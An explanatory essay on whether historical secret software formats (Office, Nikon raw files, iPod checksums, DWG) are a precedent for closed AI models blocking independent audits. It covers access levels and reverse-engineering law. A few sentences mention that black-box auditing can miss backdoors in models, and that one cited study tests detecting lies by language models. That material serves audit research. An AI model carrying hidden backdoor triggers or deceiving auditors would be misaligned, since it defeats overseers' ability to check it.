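# Secret Software Formats as a Precedent for Closed AI Models and Independent Audits

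## What a serialization format is, and the argument from precedent

Serialization turns a program's data into a sequence of bytes that can be stored or sent and later turned back into the original data. A serialization format is the set of rules that determine what each byte stands for. Publishers of commercial software have often kept their formats secret, and some also scrambled or encrypted the data, to stop rivals from making compatible products. Today, the companies that train the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models withhold much of the data that outside auditors want to examine, including the numbers that determine how a model behaves and the records of what it did. The software history looks like a precedent for the auditors' situation, but whether it is one depends on exactly what the software publishers kept secret.

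Take a program that keeps a list of people and their ages. To save the entry "Ann, 40", it might write six bytes to a file, in the usual base-16 notation:

`03 41 6E 6E 28 00`

A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and nothing in the file shows what each number is for. A reader who has the rules can decode the bytes in order. The first byte gives the length of the name, so 03 means that three letters follow. In the common character code ASCII, 41 is "A" and 6E is "n", so the name is "Ann". The last two bytes hold the age as one number, low byte first. The low byte, 28, is 40 in decimal (2 × 16 + 8), and the high byte, 00, adds nothing, so the age is 40.

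Suppose a reader has every rule except the byte order and assumes the high byte comes first. The age becomes 40 × 256, or 10,240. The reader's program would report no error, because 10,240 is a valid two-byte number. Only someone who knew the field held an age would notice anything odd.

A machine can send the parts of a number in either order, and neither order is the right one. Cohen (1980), in *On Holy Wars and a Plea for Peace*, traced the quarrel over byte order to serialization, since the question arises only when the parts have to be sent one after another. Cohen named the two camps Little-Endians and Big-Endians, after the egg-breakers in *Gulliver's Travels*, and proposed tossing a coin, arguing that agreeing on an order matters more than which order is chosen. Much of any format consists of conventions like this, and even an arbitrary convention can prevent people who do not know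 it from reading the data.

*XDR* (Eisler, 2006), a published standard for moving data between unlike computers, lays out the same entry differently. It stores every length and every ordinary whole number in four bytes, high byte first, and pads text with zeros to a multiple of four bytes. "Ann, 40" then takes twelve bytes: `00 00 00 03 41 6E 6E 00 00 00 00 28`. XDR does not label its data, so even a reader who has the standard must also know that this record is text followed by a number.

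The Library of Congress' *Formats, Evaluation Factors, and Relationships*, a guide to preserving digital files, adopts the definition of a format as "a byte-serialized encoding of an information model". Here the information model is a name and an age, and both byte sequences encode it. A specification is a document that describes a format fully enough for someone else to write a program that reads it. According to the Library of Congress, the developers of the image format JPEG 2000 reportedly tested their specification by giving it to several programmers independently and asking each to write a viewer from it alone.

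### Four ways to close a format

People call a format "closed" in at least four different situations, and an outsider's prospects are different in each.

The mildest form of secrecy is an unpublished specification, where an outsider has the file but not the document that explains it. The Library of Congress treats "disclosure" as a matter of degree and gives more weight to complete documentation than to approval by a standards body. An outsider who owns a copy of the program can make some headway without documentation by saving "Ann, 41", seeing that the byte 28 has changed to 29, and inferring that this byte stores the age. This is reverse engineering, which means working out how a product or format functions by studying it without the maker's documents. The six bytes in this example would take an afternoon at most, but real formats are much larger. The published PDF specification grew from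 696 pages in 2000 to 1,310 in 2006. If Adobe had kept it secret, outsiders would have had to recover those rules one at a time.

Obfuscated data is data that a publisher has scrambled by a method that anyone with the file can undo. A simple method combines each byte with a fixed number by "exclusive or", an operation that reverses itself when repeated. With 5A as the fixed number, Ann's entry becomes `59 1B 34 34 72 5A`. The name no longer shows in a text editor, though the double letter still appears as a repeated 34. *Font Embedding for Open Container Format Files*, from the International Digital Publishing Forum (IDPF), a standards body for e-books, describes a method of this kind. It scrambles the first 1,040 bytes of a font with a 20-byte key, which a reading program computes from an identifier stored in the book. The IDPF does not claim that this is encryption and concedes that it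 will not stop a determined user. The method is meant to hinder people who have not read the font's licence. It is fully public, so a format can have a complete specification and still have obfuscated contents.

Reading encrypted data requires a key, which the publisher can keep secret. Without it, an outsider who knows from the specification that the first byte gives the length of a name still can't read the data. The Library of Congress' *Sustainability Factors*, an older and fuller version of the same guidance, describes data as transparent if a person can analyse it directly with basic tools. It calls encryption incompatible with transparency but says compression only inhibits it. Some AI developers now close off data with encryption too, by sending customers a model's reasoning in encrypted blocks.

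Last, some data never leaves the company's own computers, and outsiders see only what the product returns. Decoding skill, a specification or a key would not help them, because they have no bytes to decode. Someone has to give them the data or access to the computers that hold it. The Library of Congress' seven factors for judging a format, which include disclosure, transparency and technical protection, do not cover this case, presumably because an archive starts with a file it already has.

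### Secrets, models and auditors

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any kind of business or technical information can be a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, adds that the information must actually be secret. Information that a competitor could readily discover by proper means does not qualify. A file layout or a set of model weights could pass this test, though a layout that any competent programmer can work out from a few sample files might not.

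Interoperability is the ability of products from different makers to read and use each other's data. The European Union's Software Directive, available on the legal database EUR-Lex, defines it as the ability both to exchange information and to use the information exchanged. If two programs can exchange Ann's file but one reads her age as 10,240, they meet only the first requirement. The directive also excludes the ideas behind a program's interfaces from copyright, so a publisher that doesn't want rivals to use those ideas has a reason to keep them secret.

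An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work. The developer's software serializes the weights into files to store or move the model, and this is the most direct link between AI models and the older software formats.

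A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its visible answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this text "chain-of-thought" and note that it can reveal capabilities and risks that the final answer does not show. A log is a record that software keeps of what a model received, produced and did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating AI systems after an incident, lists several kinds of records an investigator may have, including the prompts and standing instructions in force, logs of the computers that ran the model, and traces of the actions the model took and the software tools it called.

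An auditor is an outside person or body that examines a model or developer and reports on it. Many writers prefer "evaluator" or "assessor". Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more strictly, for a systematic examination in which a qualified party gathers evidence and gives assurance that an organisation meets a standard or that its statements are accurate. For the most capable models, they also require deep, secure access to non-public information. Under their definition, someone who tests only the public version of a chatbot may produce a useful assessment but has not conducted a frontier AI audit.

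The terms for how much an auditor can see come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes) and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two. The paper adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

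Writers agree fairly well about what black-box access includes, but much less about grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues count reasoning traces and samples of internal logs as grey-box. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a black-box evaluator can see reasoning traces in some cases. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the grey-box investigator has the logs but none of the model's internals, and is typically a company that deploys someone else's model. Writers also disagree about training data, which Brundage and colleagues include in white-box access and Casper and colleagues exclude. Because of these differences, readers can't tell from the term "grey-box access" whether an auditor saw any logs, so it is safer to name what the auditor saw.

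### The argument and the evidence it needs

The argument from precedent has four premises:

1. Software publishers kept their formats secret to deter compatible products.
2. AI developers have the same motive for keeping weights and logs closed.
3. Secrecy of the format stops outsiders from reading what they need.
4. Auditors are in the same position as rivals, and the secrecy stops both in the same way.

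The conclusion is that closed AI formats will block audits until outsiders decode them or the law opens them.

The step from premise 2 to premise 3 may fail because premise 2 concerns weights and logs, while premise 3 concerns formats. The step works if a missing specification, a scrambled file or a missing key keeps outsiders from reading the weights and logs. If outsiders never receive the data, they have nothing to decode, and half of the conclusion no longer follows.

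Premise 1 is about publishers' motives, so the best evidence is what people at those companies wrote to each other at the time. Internal memos and testimony about cases such as the Microsoft Office formats would support it if they show executives weighing what a rival could do with the specification. Other explanations would weaken it, such as a lack of time to write the documentation or programmers wanting to be free to change the format with each release. Rivals' difficulty reading a format is weak evidence, because an undocumented format is hard to read whatever the reason for the missing documentation.

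The reasons companies give for withholding information are hard to trust as evidence about premise 2. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that companies resist auditors' requests for access on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy. Brundage and colleagues mention that developers also withhold some details for security, such as how they expect people to misuse models to build chemical or biological weapons, so as not to help anyone do it. A company can cite whichever of these reasons sounds best, so its conduct is better evidence. If developers withhold what a competitor could use and release the rest, that supports premise 2.

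The word "same" in premise 2 also needs testing. Software publishers worried that rival programs could open their customers' files. AI developers may worry instead about distillation, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Goyal and colleagues note that ordinary access through a developer's online interface is enough for distillation. If evidence showed that developers fear copying and care little about compatibility, their motive would still be commercial, but it would differ from the publishers' motive.

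Premise 3 claims that outsiders cannot read a secret format and that the part they cannot read is what they need. The first claim can be tested by giving competent outsiders the files without the specification and timing how long they take to build a working reader. If they manage it with modest effort, the premise fails for that format. The second claim is disputed in the case of audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues, writing earlier the same year, hold that there are too many possible inputs to search and that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures outside the usual tests, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). These positions are compatible, since black-box access could be necessary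 but not sufficient. Measuring how much further access improves audits would help. Goyal and colleagues simulate audits by training small neural networks to do an auditor's task with varying amounts of access, data and computing capacity. If more access does not improve performance on a task, closed internals do little to hinder that audit. The value of access differed across their three tasks, which ranged from estimating a classifier's bias to detecting lies by language models.

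Premise 4 extends the argument from rivals, who want to use the data to build a product, to auditors, who want to use it to reach and report a finding. The clearest support for the premise would be audits that failed because the auditor had a file or log but could not decode it. Arrangements that let auditors read what competitors may not would count against it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. Casper and colleagues describe a version for AI, "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. How often developers grant such terms can be checked in contracts, published audit reports, and lists of what auditors requested and received.

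Those records should also show why an audit stalled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical black-box investigator as a regulator or response team that arrives after an incident and cannot gain deeper access without the model holder's cooperation. A better decoder can make a file readable, but it cannot overcome a refusal to cooperate.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion allows only two solutions, decoding and legal compulsion, so a third would disprove it. The Library of Congress raised one for software. A publisher could deposit the full documentation of a secret format in escrow with a trusted archive, which could then preserve the files without making the specification public.

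## Why and how software publishers kept formats secret

Commentators have long accused software publishers, especially Microsoft, of keeping formats secret to shut out compatible products, but they rarely cite documents as evidence. In a typical opinion piece, published on the technology site OSNews while Office 2003 was in development, a programmer called proprietary data formats a main ingredient of Microsoft's success over two decades but cited no memo or testimony. One reader replied that a proprietary format can't lock in customers until a company has some. Economists had already reached a similar conclusion.

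### Why the market leader gains from a closed format

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied products that become more useful as more people use them. Telephones are the clearest example, and word processors are another if their users exchange documents. Buyers care about how many other users they can reach with the product, which depends on whether different firms' products work together.

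Suppose two word processors, A and B, are equally good, but A has 90 users and B has 10. Buyers value each program by the number of users they can exchange files with. That number is 100 for both programs if their formats are compatible, but 90 for A and 10 for B if they are not.

Compatibility would therefore raise A's value by 10 and B's by 90, but A's maker would lose from it. In Katz and Shapiro's model, two otherwise identical products can both sell only if the difference in their prices equals the difference in what their networks are worth. A can therefore cost 80 more than B and still sell when formats are closed, but has to match B's price when they are open. B's maker wants open formats because it would no longer have to charge 80 less than A.

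This example holds the number of users fixed. In the full model, firms decide how much to sell, and buyers choose according to how large they expect each network to become. The price a firm can charge is

p = a + v(y) − z

where a is what the keenest buyer would pay for the product with no network at all, v(y) is the extra value of a network of y users, and z is the total sales of all firms. Katz and Shapiro set production costs at zero. Each firm's sales then equal its price in equilibrium, so its profit is its sales squared.

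For example, let a be 10 and v(y) be 5.5 times the square root of y (illustrative figures, not Katz and Shapiro's). If the formats are incompatible and buyers expect everyone to choose A, A sells 16 units at a price of 10 + 22 − 16 = 16. B has no network to offer and sells nothing. If the formats are compatible, total sales rise to 25, and each firm sells 12.5 units at a price of 10 + 27.5 − 25 = 12.5.

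| | Incompatible formats | Compatible formats |
|---|---|---|
| A's profit | 256 | 156.25 |
| B's profit | 0 | 156.25 |
| Combined profit | 256 | 312.5 |
| Buyers' surplus (value to them beyond the price) | 128 | 312.5 |

Everyone except A is better off with compatible formats, so the outcome depends on whether A can prevent them. If compatibility requires a joint standard, A can refuse to join. But B may be able to build what Katz and Shapiro call an adapter, which makes one firm's product work with another's without the other firm's help. A program that reads a rival's files is an adapter. In the example, B will build one if it costs less than 156.25, and A would spend up to 99.75 to stop it. Keeping the format secret is one way to raise B's costs. Katz and Shapiro also expected larger firms to go to court to block compatibility, and pointed to the many lawsuits then under way over compatible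 video games and personal computers.

B could also offer to buy the specification. Any fee between 99.75 and 156.25 would leave both firms better off, so a publisher might keep a format from the public and still license it to chosen companies.

Katz and Shapiro concede that a firm may not invest in building a network if it can't profit from the network's size, much as an inventor may not invest without a patent. They also found that a small firm can have too strong an incentive to build an adapter, because part of its gain is business taken from the leader. But small firms do not always want compatibility. Katz and Shapiro's *Product Introduction with Network Externalities* (1992) finds that the firm introducing a new technology is biased against making it compatible with the old one.

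### The Gates message

The best-known internal document about Microsoft's motives is exhibit 6508 in *Comes v. Microsoft*, a consumer antitrust suit in Iowa. It is an email exchange from the afternoon of 5 December 1998. *Bill Gates* (Schestowitz, 2009), a post on a site that campaigns against Microsoft, reproduces the text.

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, wrote to Steven Sinofsky and two other executives that letting other companies' browsers display Office documents very well was "one of the most destructive things we could do to the company". He told them to stop putting any effort into it and to make the documents depend on proprietary features of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser. Anything else, he wrote, would be suicide for the Windows platform.

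Sinofsky replied about four hours later that requiring Internet Explorer outright would be a "complete non-starter with customers". Office 2000 already needed it for nearly everything beyond basic display, including PowerPoint's default web output. When Sinofsky used PowerPoint to put holiday pictures online, a dozen friends and relatives wrote to say they couldn't see them. At an Office 2000 event for 500 people in Boston, audience members raised their hands every time the presenter showed a browser, to ask about other browsers. Sinofsky expected each release of Office to rely more on Internet Explorer as more people used it, so the disagreement was more about how fast to increase that reliance than whether to do so.

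Gates answered that the current support was "just right". It worked with competing browsers but gave people a clear reason to prefer Microsoft's. Gates added that Microsoft should not make great efforts in future to add features to web standards to benefit Office, and should consider patenting the features it did add.

The exchange is strong evidence that Microsoft's chief executive saw compatibility as a competitive threat and told staff to limit it, but much weaker evidence about secret file formats. Gates was writing about the web pages that Office produced, not about Word's .doc files or Excel's .xls files. He proposed relying on features that only one browser had, which would work even if Microsoft documented every one of them. He wanted to protect Windows, even if that made Office somewhat less useful. Sinofsky was in effect describing the 10 units of value that A's users lose when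 A closes its format, and by the end of the afternoon Gates had accepted part of the argument, which is missing from accounts that quote only the first message.

Gates seems to have held the view for some time. Linux Today's *Smoking email suggests Gates ordered PDA techno sabotage* relays a court declaration about a January 1997 email in which Gates reportedly told staff that not forcing Office users onto Internet Explorer would be the wrong strategy. However, this paraphrase comes from Microsoft's opponents in a lawsuit, and it too concerns browsers.

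### Spolsky's account of the Office formats

In 2008, Microsoft published the specifications of its older Office formats. The one for Excel 97–2003 ran to 349 pages. A week later, Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked on Excel at Microsoft, published *Why are the Microsoft Office file formats so complicated?* on his blog, Joel on Software. He argued that Microsoft had not obfuscated the formats on purpose, although he expected readers to conclude that it had.

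Much of the formats' complexity came from the need for speed. Early versions of Excel for Windows had to run comfortably on a 20 MHz processor with about 1 MB of memory. The fastest way to load a file was to copy its bytes straight into memory, so the file's layout matched the layout of the program's data in memory. Word's "Fast Save" usually appended only the latest changes to the file. This cut the time to save a long document from thirty seconds to one, but deleted text stayed in the file.

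Office also relied on shared libraries, ready-made code that came with Windows. One handled drawings, and another let a single file hold several kinds of content, such as a spreadsheet inside a letter. Microsoft's programmers could use these libraries with little effort, but an outsider writing a program from scratch to read Office files on another system had to reproduce them.

The rest came from the software's history. Spolsky's example is the first record in the Excel specification, called 1904. The specification explains only that it indicates whether the file uses "the 1904 date system". Excel for the Mac counted days from 1 January 1904 because the Mac's operating system did. Excel for Windows counted from 1900 because it had to import files from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, which did the same. A program that confuses the two systems gets every date wrong by 1,462 days and, as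 with Ann's age in the wrong byte order, reports no error.

According to Spolsky, Microsoft's programmers assumed that only Word would read Word files, chose whatever was fast and needed the least code, and left the exchange of documents to a separate format, RTF. He also doubted that the published specification would help much, since a perfect clone of Word would take thousands of years of programmers' work and the specification would save a few minutes of it. For example, Word's "Keep With Next" option keeps a paragraph on the same page as the one after it. A rival might need a minute to write the code that reads this setting, but weeks to rebuild its page layout to obey it.

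### Telling intended from accidental obscurity

One test is what the awkward feature does for the publisher's own program. Copying memory straight to disk made Word and Excel faster, so Microsoft would have had reason to do it even without competitors. Scrambling a setting slightly slows the publisher's own software, which must unscramble it, and has no benefit for that software.

Which data is obscured also helps show whether a publisher meant to keep a format secret. Obscurity caused by haste or old code should be spread through a file more or less at random, so if the only scrambled item is the one that rival products need, the scrambling was probably deliberate. The publisher's reaction when outsiders decode the format is further evidence, since a company that doesn't care about compatible products has no reason to change the scheme or send a lawyer's letter.

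By these tests, the design of the Office formats looks accidental. Spolsky's account, however, covers only the design, not the decision to withhold the specification. The entry for the 1904 record suggests that Microsoft's documentation was poor, which might have made publication seem pointless or embarrassing. Microsoft may also have seen no reason to help its rivals. The Gates message makes that easy to believe but doesn't prove it. The Office formats, the most familiar example of secret formats, are therefore one of the weaker pieces of evidence for premise 1.

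The lack of a published specification was never a complete barrier. Long before 2008, other word processors and spreadsheets could open ordinary Office files, though with errors. They could not reproduce the files with anything close to full fidelity, as much for the reasons Spolsky gave as for lack of a specification. Microsoft published the Excel 97 format around eleven years after the program's release, following long European antitrust pressure on the company over interoperability. By then, Office 2007 had replaced the binary files as the default with formats based on XML, a text notation that labels data.

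### Encrypting part of a file: Nikon's white balance

A raw file holds a camera sensor's readings before any processing. To turn them into a picture, a program needs the white balance, a setting that corrects for the colour of the light. In 2005 Nikon encrypted this setting in the raw files of its D2X, D2Hs and D50 cameras. Earlier Nikon models had left it unencrypted.

Thomas Knoll, who co-created Adobe Photoshop, publicly complained in April 2005 about Nikon's encryption of the white balance setting. Imaging Resource's *Nikon encrypts RAW file data* (2005) reported that Adobe had signed a confidentiality agreement to use Nikon's software kit, but that Nikon had not answered Adobe's request to decrypt the setting directly. The kit was a poor substitute because it carried out the whole conversion from sensor readings to picture, which was where Adobe and others competed with Nikon. Without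 the setting, a rival program had to ask the photographer for it or guess.

The encryption was weak. *Many manufacturers obfuscate their RAW data, including Canon* (pizza, 2007), a reader's comment on a Linux news site, quotes an account by Dave Coffin, who wrote the free raw-file program dcraw. Coffin broke Nikon's scheme on 15 April and released a working update two days later. Phase One, Sony, Foveon and Canon used similar schemes, and Coffin told curious readers to find the decryption code by searching dcraw for the symbol for exclusive or, the operation that scrambled Ann's entry.

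A small company, Bibble Labs, also broke the scheme. Engadget's *Nikon's RAW photo encryption broken… twice* (2005) reported that Adobe still held back because it feared a lawsuit under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law against tools that get around copyright protection. It was far from clear that the law applied, and only a court could settle the question. Imaging Resource pointed out that the copyright in a raw file arguably belongs to the photographer, who could then decide who may read it.

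Nikon explained itself on 22 April in an advisory that Imaging Resource's *Nikon responds to RAW file queries* (2005) printed in full. The company said it protected the format to ensure "faithful reproduction of the photographer's creative intentions", and that any "bona fide" software company could apply in writing for the kit and get it free. Engadget's *Nikon responds to RAW file encryption controversy* (2005) reports that a Nikon representative, asked to name one company that had used the kit to build compatible software, said this was confidential.

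The stated reason does not fit the facts well. Hiding the white balance made other programs' colours less faithful, because they had to guess it. Nikon also sold its own converter, Nikon Capture, as an extra. Imaging Resource thought it understandable that a camera maker would encrypt raw files to choose which competitors could open them and to earn money from software or licences, but doubted that Nikon would gain more than it lost in camera sales. Sony had encrypted data in the raw files of an earlier camera and then allowed Adobe to decrypt it. These companies wanted to decide who could make compatible products and on what terms, rather than prevent all of them, as the licensing case in Katz and Shapiro's model would suggest. Premise 1 is more accurate if stated this way.

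The dispute ended in early September 2005. Wetpixel's *Photoshop CS2 Now Reads As-Shot D2x Whitebalance Info* (2005) includes a statement dated 2 September in which Adobe and Nikon promised to cooperate, while Reviewed's *Photoshop RAW to Read Encoded Nikon White Balance Information* (2005) dates the announcement to 5 September. Nikon supplied a second, much smaller kit that only read the white balance and left the rest of the conversion to the program using it. Coffin got past the encryption within a few weeks of photographers noticing it, but the threat of a lawsuit delayed Adobe for about five months.

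Nikon continued to scramble other data. In 2023 a user of ExifTool, a free program that reads photo metadata, wanted the tilt angles that newer Nikon cameras record. Xavier_OM (2023), in *Question about unknown Nikon camera and encrypted maker notes*, found that the key consists of the camera's serial number and shutter count. Both are stored unscrambled in the same file, so the scheme is obfuscation rather than encryption. Xavier_OM then recovered the angles for another model by extending one condition in ExifTool's code.

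A newer Nikon format has kept free software out for longer than the 2005 encryption did, without any such trick. Several recent Nikon cameras offer "High Efficiency" raw files. Photography Life's *Nikon HE versus Lossless Compressed NEF Files* explains that these use compression technology from intoPIX to save space and allow longer bursts of shots. When LibRaw (2025), a widely used free library for raw files, added support for the Nikon Z f, it covered only the standard and lossless files. In spring 2026 a hobbyist spent a month on the format with the AI model Claude and got a recognisable picture with the wrong colours. In the forum thread "Nikon HE* decoder", the hobbyist wondered whether publishing the findings would infringe intoPIX's copyrights or patents. A later post reported that the decoder failed on files from another camera, the Z6 III. Donatzsky (2026), a participant in the discussion,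 wrote that intoPIX earns money by licensing its decoder and apparently insists that others use it. The format would still pass the test for accidental obscurity, since the compression does useful work in Nikon's cameras.

### Rejecting other programs' files: Apple's iPod

An iPod keeps a database of the songs on it. Apple never officially supported other companies' software for managing that database, but the format was fairly simple and several programs could write it. In September 2007 Apple added a checksum, a short number that a program computes from the rest of the data.

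A toy example shows how this can shut out other programs. The checksum is the sum of the six bytes in Ann's entry, divided by 256, keeping only the remainder, which is 72. Any program that knows the rule can calculate it, and a mismatch is a sign of accidental damage. If the rule also adds the device's serial number, 200, and a secret constant, 17, before dividing, the checksum becomes 33. An outsider can still read Ann's age, but if a program changes it to 41 without also changing the checksum to 34, the device rejects the whole file.

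Will Fisher, who wrote an iPod plug-in for the music player Winamp, reported on 14 September in *Apple Cuts Off Linux iPod Users* (Fisher, 2007) that a new iPod would show 0 songs if its check failed, and he asked for help in finding the checksum method. Two days later, *Apple's new iPod checksum cracked by GtkPod coders* (Paul, 2007) reported that volunteers had succeeded. The work took 36 hours, according to an anonymous account in Slashdot's *New iPod Checksum Cracked, Linux Supported*. Make magazine's site explained that the checksum depended on the contents of the song library and the device's unique ID.

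People disagreed at once about Apple's purpose. Metzger (2007), in *iPods using cryptographic hash so they only work with iTunes?*, thought the "magic numbers" in the algorithm, fixed values that an outsider would have to discover, suggested that it was meant to do more than check for damage. But hpp (2007), in the reader's comment *iPod Linux lock-out defeated (PC Pro)*, argued that checksums are a normal way to catch a corrupted file or an interrupted transfer, and that a company that meant to exclude rivals could have used a digital signature, which would have been much harder to defeat.

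The point about signatures is weaker than it looks. iTunes wrote the database on the customer's computer, so Apple would have had to either put the signing key in every copy of iTunes, where someone could look for it, or send each database update through its servers. The device ID is harder to explain innocently, because Apple didn't need it to detect damage. Still, the design alone is inconclusive, and what Apple did next is better evidence.

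Miguel de Icaza, a prominent free-software programmer, warned in *iPods Hash Puzzle Unlocked* (2007) that breaking the scheme was not a long-term solution because Apple could make it harder each time. Apple later changed it. CentOS's copy of the documentation for libgpod, a library for managing iPods from Linux, lists the 2007 scheme as fully reverse-engineered and a different one, called hash72, for later devices.

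Hobbyists used BluWiki, a free public wiki, to discuss how to work out the newer scheme. In November 2008 Apple's lawyers cited the DMCA and demanded that OdioWorks, the company that ran the site, remove the pages. OdioWorks complied, but in April 2009 it sued Apple with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and asked a court to declare the discussion lawful. Apple withdrew its demand that July, saying it no longer used the code in question. OdioWorks then dropped the suit, so no court ruled on whether the pages were legal.

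marcan.st's *Syncing music in new iDevices with Linux* (2011) reports that by January 2011 Apple had changed the method again for the iPad, the iPhone 4 and the latest iPod touch, and nobody had yet worked it out. Owners who had removed Apple's restrictions from their devices could edit a setting to bring back an older method, but everyone else had to wait. The first barrier had lasted only days, but outsiders had to start again with each replacement. Apple's changes and its legal threat are stronger evidence than the checksum alone that it intended to exclude rivals. In every version, though, the checksum stopped other programs only from writing the song list, not from reading it.

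### Marking a file's origin: Autodesk's DWG

AutoCAD, Autodesk's drafting program, saves drawings in a format called DWG. The Open Design Alliance, a consortium of software companies founded in 1998, reverse-engineered DWG and supplied its members with code to read and write it. By the mid-2000s Autodesk could no longer rely on secrecy to stop rivals from reading and writing DWG files.

AutoCAD 2007, released in 2006, instead wrote a coded mark called TrustedDWG into each file to show that the drawing was last saved by a program made or licensed by Autodesk. AutoCAD would still open a file without the mark, but first warned the user that it came from elsewhere. Autodesk presented this as protection against badly written files that might cause errors, but the mark shows only who made a file, not whether it is sound.

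The Alliance worked out the mark within months and added it to its own code, so its members' files opened without a warning. In November 2006, Autodesk sued under trademark law in federal court in Seattle, because the mark contained its name and a rival that copied it was in effect passing off its files as Autodesk's. The court quickly issued a temporary order against the Alliance. The parties settled in April 2007. The Alliance agreed to leave the mark out, and Autodesk toned down the warning in AutoCAD 2008.

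The mark failed as a technical obstacle in its first year, but the legal claim behind it succeeded, and the mark is still in use. It never kept anyone from reading a drawing. The Alliance's members kept producing DWG files, and their customers saw a milder notice when they opened them in AutoCAD. In 2020 Autodesk joined the Alliance, mainly to use the Alliance's tools for IFC, an open format for building designs.

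## Reverse engineering, the courts and forced disclosure

None of the disputes over Nikon's, Apple's and Autodesk's formats ended in a final ruling, so how far outsiders may legally go remains unsettled. Other cases come closer to an answer, including several on whether outsiders may reverse engineer a format and a very long one on whether a regulator can make a publisher explain its format to them.

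### The right to work out a format

A patent holder can stop even people who arrived at the same invention independently, but has to publish the invention and usually loses the right after twenty years. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and faces no time limit, but can act only against people who obtained the information improperly, for example by theft or by breaking a promise of confidence. US federal law excludes reverse engineering from these improper means. A 2016 EU directive also lets people take apart and test a product they lawfully hold, unless they have validly agreed not to. A rival who buys a copy of a program, saves "Ann, 41" and compares the bytes therefore doesn't break trade secret law.

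The rival must, however, obtain the product and the information honestly. Adobe had a confidentiality agreement with Nikon, so anything it learned from Nikon's kit could have become a problem if it later decoded the white balance itself. A programmer who had only the camera's files did not have this problem.

Copyright is a bigger obstacle. Comparing files is not always enough, so an outsider may need to read the program that writes them. Publishers normally sell programs as machine code, so the outsider has to decompile it, or translate it back into something a programmer can follow. This involves copying and translating the program, and only the copyright owner has the right to do either.

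The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the current version of a 1991 law, treats observation and decompiling separately. Under Article 5, anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test it while running it in the ordinary way. Article 6 permits decompiling without the owner's permission, but on much stricter conditions:

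- Decompiling must be indispensable for getting the information that an independently created program needs to interoperate with other programs.
- The person doing it must have the right to use a copy, or act for someone who does.
- The information must not already be readily available to them.
- They may decompile only the parts of the program that matter for interoperability.
- They may not use the results for any other goal, pass them on unless interoperability requires it, or use them to write a program that is substantially similar in expression.

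The toy checksum included a secret constant of 17. Under Article 5, an outsider could discover that the checksum changes whenever Ann's age does. If finding the constant required decompiling the program, Article 6 would allow a rival to do that in order to make a compatible product. An auditor looking for a dangerous fault in the same program could not rely on Article 6, because a safety check is a different goal. The rival therefore has a right that the auditor lacks, although Premise 4 puts them in the same position.

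The leading European case on file formats is *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012). SAS Institute sells software for statistical analysis, and its customers write their own programs in the SAS language. World Programming Limited (WPL), a British company, built a rival product that could run those programs. It had no access to SAS's source code, the human-readable text of the software, and worked from the manuals and licensed copies of the software. SAS sued in London, and the English court referred the questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the EU. The judges there held that a program's functionality, its programming language and the format of its data files are not forms of expression of the program, so copyright in the program does not cover them. They also confirmed that a licensee may study a program to find out the ideas behind it.

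*Reverse engineering and copyright in programming languages and data file formats* (Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice, 2013) points out that the ruling left open whether a file format could have copyright as a work in its own right. A publisher would have to show that the format was its author's own intellectual creation. That would be hard to argue for a decision to put the low byte first, but perhaps easier for a large and unusual format.

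US courts reached a similar position through fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In *Sega v Accolade* (1992), the game publisher Accolade bought a Sega console and several cartridges, converted the games' code into readable form, and wrote its own games from notes on what the console required. The Ninth Circuit held that copying the code was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study its functional parts and no other way to see them.

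Sega had also built a lock into its newer consoles, which ran a cartridge only if they found the letters SEGA at a certain place in its code. The consoles then displayed a message that Sega had made or licensed the game. Accolade copied the letters, and Sega sued under trademark law, much as Autodesk later did over its TrustedDWG mark. Sega lost this point as well, because it had itself tied the false message to something every game needed to run. Autodesk's rivals had a weaker argument that they needed the mark, because AutoCAD opened unmarked drawings anyway.

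Section 1201(f) of the DMCA, the 1998 law that worried Adobe, makes an exception for interoperability. A person who may lawfully use a copy of a program may get past a lock to find out what an independently written program needs to work with it, and may share the findings for that purpose. Its definition of interoperability is almost word for word the European one. However, the exception concerns programs working with other programs, and Nikon had encrypted a setting in a photographer's file. A court might not have extended the exception to that case, which helps explain Adobe's five months of caution. Section 1201(f) also does not cover research for its own sake, and in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research.

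### What contracts can still forbid

In some countries, a licence can take away some of these rights. In the EU, Article 8 of the directive voids any contract term that contradicts Article 6 or the right to observe, study and test. American courts have been more willing to enforce such terms. In *Bowers v Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld a licence that banned reverse engineering, even if copyright law alone would have allowed it. Two years later, in *Davidson v Jung*, the Eighth Circuit enforced a similar ban against volunteers who had built a free replacement for the game company Blizzard's online service. It also rejected their defence under section 1201(f).

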